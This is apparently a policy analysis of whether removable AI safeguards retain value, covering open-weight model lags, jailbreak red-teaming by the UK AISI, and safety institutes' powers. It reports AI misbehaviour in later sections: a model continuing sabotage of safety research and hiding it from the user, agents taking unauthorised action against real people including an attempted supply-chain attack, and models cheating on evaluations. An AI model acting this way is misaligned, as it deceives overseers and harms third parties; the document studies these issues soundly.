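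## Whether safeguards that fail later are worth having

The third premise is that protection is worth little if it will eventually fail. This is true if nothing useful can happen before the failure, so the premise depends on how long the protection lasts and what defenders can do in that time.

### The adaptation buffer

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards will not stop all misuse, but argues that they are still useful. Better algorithms and more efficient computing keep lowering the cost of building a model with any given ability, so more developers can build one each year, and it becomes very hard to ensure that all of them protect it well. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which criminals get the ability cheaply. This delay can lengthen the adaptation buffer, which is the time between defenders learning of or anticipating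 a dangerous ability and malicious people being able to use it in practice.

Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI, a research group, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. At list prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 each with DeepSeek.

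Suppose a company finds that its new hosted model has a dangerous ability. Attackers can get that ability by defeating the model's safeguards, which takes them H months, or by waiting L months for an open-weight model that has it. The buffer is the shorter of the two:

B = min(H, L)

If L is six, safeguards that last six months delay attackers as long as permanent ones would, while safeguards that fail on the first day don't delay them at all. The third premise does not distinguish safeguards that fail after six months from those that fail on the first day, because both eventually fail.

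### How far open-weight models lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available hosted model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3, when Raschka did the calculation, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

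The 64 days is the better measure of a buffer because it is how long the public could get that level of ability only from hosted models. The 93 days is the time since hosted models first reached the best performance now available to download, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The lags for other models at release varied widely, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

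Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which were then about six to seven months old. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

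Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from the dates. Epoch published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, and it counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. If GPT-5.5 was the first publicly available model to score 160, Raschka's method would put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind at release.

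The lag also depends on which ability is tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general index. But in a UK–US test of its ability to attack computer systems, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, July 2026).

The choice of test can affect the result even within one subject. In July, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, one of which needs 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model may stall because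 it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
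| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

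For hacking, then, defenders have recently had about four to seven months. All of these estimates count from the release of a hosted model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a company can give defenders more time by warning them before a release. The estimates are also poor forecasts. In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two hosted models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched those jumps by November.

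### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two hosted models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic called Mythos the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, and it expected other models to gain this ability soon.

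GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days later, and its score on Epoch's hacking index, 162, is close to Mythos Preview's 165. After that, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model could not have preserved the buffer alone, because anyone who could reliably jailbreak GPT-5.5 would have had similar help by late April. Much of the remaining delay therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards, which are of a kind that experts can eventually defeat. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK institute's record suggests that a skilled team could have found one.

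Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then released the weights. The release came about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

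By then, the defenders in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker on Epoch's index, so the buffer may have lasted somewhat longer than five months.

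The figure of 10,000 counts discoveries, and a discovery protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. How much a head start achieves therefore depends on how quickly defenders work. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every h weeks, the share still open after T weeks is

2^(−T/h)

Suppose h is six weeks for a web browser that updates itself. After 20 weeks, about a tenth of the flaws remain. For a machine whose owners replace half of the vulnerable units every two years, h is 104 weeks, and 88 per cent of the flaws remain after the same 20 weeks. Both values of h are invented, but some systems are patched much more slowly than others. SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article on GLM-5.2, quotes a warning that old security cameras, door controls and building heating systems get few updates, and that their owners often don't know what they have.

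Repairing software also creates a brief danger, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Attackers with a capable model may now need only hours or days to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. Software companies could use a buffer to start sending out fixes as soon as they publish them.

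It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected a leak to lead to more attacks, but thought it would speed up existing trends rather than create a new level of danger. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos.

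Lambert's evidence is that little harm followed GLM-5.3, but defenders had already had almost five months to prepare. The harm could have been limited because the danger had been exaggerated or because the preparation had worked. Later, a wave of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, strained emergency response teams. Lambert still largely stands by his view, though he says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly period of repairs. October does not settle the argument either, because more announced flaws can mean that defenders are finding and fixing them faster.

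### Biology needs a longer delay

A few extra months help defenders much less with biological threats than with software flaws. The fastest vaccines ever developed, those for Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals. Defenders can also look for software flaws that already exist, but learning that models can help with dangerous biology doesn't tell them which pathogen someone will make. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but this gives limited protection while customers can go to companies that don't. Getting nearly all companies to screen takes years of negotiation and lawmaking.

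Open-weight models may already be able to do some of this work. The UK institute first saw models write feasible protocols for its laboratory tasks in late 2024. In December 2025 it used outside data to estimate that open-weight models generally lag by four to eight months. If that lag also applied to biology, open-weight models could write such protocols by about the summer of 2025, long before vaccines or screening could have caught up.

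Delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose that once an ability is widely available, the chance of a serious attack is 2 per cent a year. A six-month delay then avoids about one percentage point of risk, as long as attackers do not postpone their plans. For a harm as large as a pandemic, that reduction could justify considerable expense. But the benefit is much smaller than what a software company gains by repairing most of its known flaws in the same six months.

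Protection against biological misuse therefore needs to last for years. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous material out of training data was far harder to undo than refusal training, so filtering may provide some of that protection if most developers do it.

### Attackers can choose the weakest model

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one model achieves little when others are nearly as good and free to download. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users.

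This objection holds for any ability that a weakly protected model already has. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI had even less trouble with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of its hacking tests. Each successful attack on the simulated networks cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). An attacker has no reason to jailbreak Fable 5.2 for something Kimi can already do.

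The objection does not apply to abilities that only the newest hosted models have. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. An attacker who needed that extra ability had to defeat the safeguards on one of a few hosted models. Safeguards are therefore most valuable on a new model and lose value as other models catch up.

The buffer also depends on several companies at once. If three hosted models share an ability and attackers can jailbreak one of them in a day, strong safeguards on the other two add almost no protection. FAR.AI's cost estimates from July show how much this protection can vary between companies. The company with the weakest safeguards may do little harm while its model is less capable than the others, but a great deal if its model becomes the most capable.

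### A released model remains available

AISI calls the open release of a model with dangerous abilities a persistent and irreversible risk. The model remains available after the buffer ends, and it can become more dangerous as people improve the software around it. AISI raised a leading model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by giving it better instructions and tools. AISI's best setup needed only about 13 per cent as much text from the model to solve a quarter of the tasks.

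However, defenders can tolerate the model remaining available if its abilities stop mattering, as the ability to find Log4Shell did. They can run the same open-weight model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds before they publish. New software will contain new flaws, so this work never ends, but a model of fixed ability should find fewer each year. In biology, the risk from a released model stays about the same until someone builds the missing defences.

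### False confidence

People who trust a safeguard may take more risks. A company might release a more dangerous model because its filters did well in a test, or a hospital might put off replacing old computers because access to the best hacking models is restricted. When the safeguard fails, both could be worse off than if they had never relied on it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warned that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models was not evidence that they were safe. Lambert wrote that little had changed after GLM-5.3, but within weeks he was writing about Black October.

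The best answer is to publish how long a safeguard is likely to last. A hospital that hears only that Mythos is restricted may relax, but if it also hears that a comparable free model will probably arrive within four to seven months, it knows roughly how long it has to prepare. AISI presents its estimates as preparation time and notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to strengthen their basic security. But people can also trust the estimate too much. A defender who plans for seven months and gets four will have systems exposed for three, so it is safer to plan for four.

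### Costs for legitimate users

Safeguards also keep useful tools from people who would do good with them. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to users of a few closed models. This is a serious objection in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker often need the same answer. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program is unlikely to be among a company's selected partners and may wait months for a tool that large companies already have.

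Verification programmes like Anthropic's help the organisations that can pass them. The idea of a buffer also suggests a limit on how long the restriction should last. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers no longer need the hosted one, so strict filters mainly inconvenience honest users. A company could then loosen the filters for that ability and keep them for newer ones. The same reasoning would justify a longer restriction in biology, where fewer people need the dangerous answers and defenders need more time.

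### Fewer casual misusers and more evidence

Safeguards can reduce misuse even when they don't delay determined people. Most people with a passing wish to do harm will not spend weeks learning how to jailbreak a well-defended model. In Gray Swan's November contest, only about a quarter of the participants got even one prohibited answer, although they had come to try.

A rational attacker goes ahead only if

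pV > c + qF

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to them, c is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of getting caught and F is what they would lose if they were. Suppose a fraudster has an even chance of making $2,000, so that pV is $1,000, and the attempt costs $100 in time and fees. With no risk of getting caught, it is worth trying. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a penalty that the fraudster would pay $20,000 to avoid, the right-hand side rises to $1,100 and it is not. A better filter lowers p and raises c, while account checks and monitoring raise q.

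This reasoning applies to people who want money or amusement, but it barely applies to someone willing to die for a cause, or to a government's hackers, who may face no penalty at home. Casual misusers can also switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, if one is good enough for their purpose. The largest of these models need expensive hardware, but users don't need their own if a website hosts the model without filters.

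A hosted model also leaves records on the operator's computers. In late 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, an event that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats as a turning point. The attackers used Anthropic's hosted model, so the company could see what they were doing, close their accounts and warn others. The safeguards did not stop the campaign from starting, but the monitoring helped to end it.

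When attackers run a model privately, no company holds a record of their requests, so investigators lose that source of evidence. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to use privately run models for the same semi-automatic hacking that Anthropic documented on its own service. Victims would still have traces of the attack on their own networks.

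## What national safety institutes do, and what limits them

The British, American and Australian safety institutes do some checking that released models behave safely, but they spend much of their time on other work, such as measuring what models can do and advising ministers. This weakens the last premise of the claim, that a safety institute's worth lies in such checking. The institutes depend on developers' cooperation for early access to hosted models, and none of them can stop a release.

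### Three institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In May 2024 it reported that its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers. Its then director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted leading technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

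The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency. The US government tests models under agreements with their developers. It made the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Australia's AI Safety Institute is much newer and smaller. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. It works with the country's signals intelligence agency and its national science agency. Australia relies mostly on existing laws to regulate AI, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. The institute gives technical help to the regulators who apply these laws, but does not enforce anything itself.

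*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) compares the institutes' budgets in Australian dollars. Britain set aside about A$460 million for AISI in its 2025 spending review. Australia's institute gets A$29.4 million over four years, Canada's about A$50 million over five, and Singapore's about A$11 million a year. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than 600 times the Australian institute's four-year budget. An institute needs far less money than a developer because it doesn't have to build models, but it does have to hire people who could work for a developer.

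### What the institutes do

Much of the work is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, regardless of what it refuses to do. AISI tests hacking with 95 short puzzles at four levels of difficulty. It also builds cyber ranges, the simulated networks it used to compare open-weight and hosted models. One of these is the 32-step company network, called The Last Ones.

The score depends partly on how much computing the testers let a model use. AISI has found that models do better on its ranges the longer they are allowed to work, and that the best ones were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried. A low score can therefore mean that a model is weak or that the test stopped too soon.

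AISI also looks for harmful behaviour that no user has asked for. It tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a research assistant, would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. When AISI placed the model in a task where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage privately but did not mention it to the user. OpenAI reports these results but warns that the model sometimes recognised the scenario as a test, so it might behave differently outside tests.

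Red-teaming safeguards is a separate job in which testers look for ways past a developer's refusals and filters and report them to the developer. In 2025 AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. AISI also has a team that attacks the monitors AI companies use to supervise their own models.

Developers cannot fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so for these models the institutes concentrate on measuring how dangerous they are and how far they lag behind hosted ones. In July, AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

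Some of the institutes' research is useful beyond any single model. Other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. In February 2026 an AISI-led programme, which had raised £27 million, awarded its first grants to 60 projects on getting AI systems to behave as intended. In October AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

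Finally, the institutes advise governments. Beaumont describes exercises and briefings in which AISI helped national security staff plan for new AI abilities. In November 2026, AISI's current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety in 2027.

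### GPT-5.5 and the unverified repair

AISI found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. Neither completed a range that imitates an industrial control system.

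AISI also tested the safeguards meant to keep this ability from criminals. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious hacking requests. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer every request in the set, even when it was acting as an agent over many steps.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI tried to check whether the final version worked but could not because of a configuration problem, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. By then the model was available in ChatGPT and through the API.

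FAR.AI later failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's updates helped, because FAR.AI's search did not adapt to the model's replies.

### GPT-5.6 and the repeated rounds

OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-5.6 and a good deal of inside information about its safeguards, neither of which a real attacker would have. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block a flagged conversation, along with the exact policy it applied, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

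AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some got the model to do long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed as capable as before on public hacking tests.

OpenAI says that by the launch on July 9 it had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to continue the tests.

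Besides AISI, four private companies tested the safeguards. Their attacks lasted more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI also used over 700,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
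|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak left the model's ability almost intact, so stopping it depended entirely on the safeguards. They stopped most of it even before the repairs. But the result of zero applies only to that attack, and AISI's experts found others.

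OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to get past OpenAI's monitoring system every time. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, that system caught 80.6 per cent of dangerous hacking material and 94.8 per cent of dangerous biology material.

A skilled criminal without AISI's inside information would probably have needed longer than AISI's few hours, but nobody has measured how much longer.

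GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind these safeguards, was also more capable than its predecessor. It completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. AISI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, provided that someone directed it to and had already given it access to the network.

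GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the hardest puzzles and GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent. AISI had published a figure of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. The set of puzzles or the computing budget had probably changed, so scores from different AISI reports are not safe to compare.

### Kimi K3 and the test before the download

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, four days before that date, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

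On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful US models did so six and seven times.

The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asked for working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

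Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the US models' external safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to the public. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities fairly, but not what customers get. A criminal using Kimi K3 would have had the ability that the institutes measured, while one using a stronger US model would first have had to find a jailbreak.

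The evaluation was quick. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser flaws alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route to the target. Kimi K3's single success means it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself, once someone had given it a way in.

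By December the result was out of date as a guide to open-weight models, because K3's successor had roughly caught up with Mythos 5.

### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI could test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in depth because OpenAI agreed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to change this.

The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without giving it to AISI. Then, on September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report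 the next day. An American official said that the US wanted to secure its systems before sharing the models with partners, and also that the developers were "American companies".

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

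The White House dropped its request after 17 days. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the change as allowing American developers to share models with AISI early without falling out with the administration, though they don't have to.

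The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but the companies were releasing models every few weeks. Without a developer's help, AISI can still test a hosted model after release, as any customer can. But it loses the chance to report weaknesses before the public gets the model, the developer's inside information, and access to versions with safeguards switched off.

An institute can download an open-weight model and run any test it can afford, without asking anyone's permission.

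### The American testing framework

The US government has its own voluntary scheme. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a process in which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order also ruled out turning this process into a licensing system, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

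Officials finished the framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers only hacking ability and that companies can decline to take part. It also covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) adds that when the government agreed the framework with the companies, it was unclear whether or when the details would be published.

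Without the details of the government's review, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to cause concern, or what happens if it does. Customers therefore learn very little when a company says its model has been through the review.

The scheme leaves out biological weapons, where delay matters most, and open-weight models, whose refusals are easiest to remove. Government may still test models outside the scheme. CAISI, for example, helped to evaluate Kimi K3 less than two weeks before officials completed the framework.

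### The version tested and the version sold

An institute's findings apply to the version it was given. Developers may change the safeguards after a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and businesses sell tuned copies that no institute has seen.

Changing a model's filters can immediately make a red-teaming result obsolete, but it does not alter what the underlying model can do. A capability score obtained with the safeguards off therefore remains valid as long as the weights stay the same. Someone who steals those weights or finds a universal jailbreak gets roughly the ability that the institute measured.

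### When the tests themselves go wrong

Testing a model for dangerous abilities carries its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI hacking test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it works with outside testers, including how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. AISI published an account of the incident, tightened the security of its test systems, and said in October that there was more to do.

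The accident could make good tests harder to arrange, because it gives developers a defensible reason to refuse them. A test is most informative when the conditions are realistic and the safeguards are off, but an escape would also do the most damage under those conditions.

Models also cheat by solving tasks in ways the rules forbid. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent. If the testers don't notice, successful cheating inflates the model's score.

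### Who can stop a release

The US government intervened in two model releases in June 2026, and neither intervention came from a safety institute. A Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

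OpenAI agreed, and its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the limited launch on June 26 was at the government's request. General release followed 13 days later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The scheme for sharing models was supposed to be voluntary and did not yet exist, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products, so it had good reason to cooperate.

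Institutes can still influence the people who make such decisions. For instance, CAISI's good opinion of Fable 5's new safeguards probably helped Anthropic's case. But if a developer and its government both want a release, an institute that objects can only publish its findings or warn ministers.

### Bills that would add powers

Two proposals in the US Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would give the government more control over AI developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

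Each bill would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, housed in the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that refused to cooperate could not legally release its model, whereas today it can decline a test. The SAFE AI Act would also place evaluators inside companies, where they could follow a model through development and would be less likely to end up with the wrong version just before a launch.

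Neither proposal would require American companies to share anything with AISI. Butcher reports that the British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to set stricter rules for how companies running essential infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. The amendment would give the government more information about attacks, but not the right to test models.

Neither American proposal is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed the draft in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.

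## Whether removable safeguards make a safety institute useless

A safety institute that cannot block a release can still be useful if its findings change what governments, developers or defenders do. Most of the institutes' work does not depend on safeguards that hold. The claim that removable safeguards destroy most of an institute's value rests partly on the premise that its value lies in checking that released models behave safely.

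### Which tasks need safeguards to hold

Certifying a model as safe depends on its safeguards staying in place. A certificate for an open-weight model would describe the version with safeguards, which criminals have no reason to use because they can remove them. A certificate for a hosted model might hold only until somebody found a universal jailbreak. Britain's institute has never offered certificates. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes the science of testing as too new to give confident assurances that a system is safe. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute intended its evaluations to give early warning of harm, not to label systems safe or unsafe.

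An institute can measure what a model can do without any safeguards in place. Testers want them removed, and UK AISI lists breaking safeguards among its methods for finding a model's full abilities. If nobody could get past a model's refusals, its knowledge of pathogens would be of little public concern. The easier the refusals are to remove, the more closely a criminal's copy resembles the version the institute measured. Measuring capabilities is therefore more valuable if the claim's first two premises are true. UK AISI also suggested testing a model again when someone discovers a new way round safeguards, or when the developer opens a fine-tuning service.

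Searching for jailbreaks in a hosted model is useful as long as the developer can fix the ones testers find. The same search is less useful for an open-weight model. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks, but noted that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

Some safety behaviours protect the user, who has no reason to remove them. One example is resistance to hijacking by attackers, which CAISI also tested in GLM-5.2 when it works as an agent. A company that uses the model to sort its email wants it to ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. The test result therefore applies to the copy the company will run, unless fine-tuning has changed that copy.

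| Task | Does its value depend on safeguards that users can't remove? |
|---|---|
| Certifying that a model is safe | Yes |
| Checking whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests | Mostly, since the result covers only unaltered copies |
| Finding jailbreaks in a hosted model | No, if the developer can repair them |
| Measuring what a model can do without refusals | No, and easy removal makes the result more important |
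| Measuring how far open-weight models lag behind | No, for the same reason |
| Testing whether a model misbehaves unprompted or obeys hidden instructions | Mostly not, since honest users want to keep these protections |
| Advising ministers and regulators | No |

### Why misuse depends on context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that misuse would continue even if nobody could break a model's refusals. Whether text is dangerous usually depends on what someone does with it, and that information isn't available to the model.

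Their main example is phishing. A phishing message may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker need not show it to the model. To ensure that a model never wrote phishing messages, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails, and marketing departments would lose a useful tool.

They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, are ordinary biology questions. A model could avoid helping attackers entirely only by refusing to help with any bioengineering. On disinformation, they cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the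 misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. A model can't determine whether an adult consented to a nude picture, but a developer may reasonably refuse all such requests because this places only a small burden on honest users, far smaller than refusing to write any emails would.

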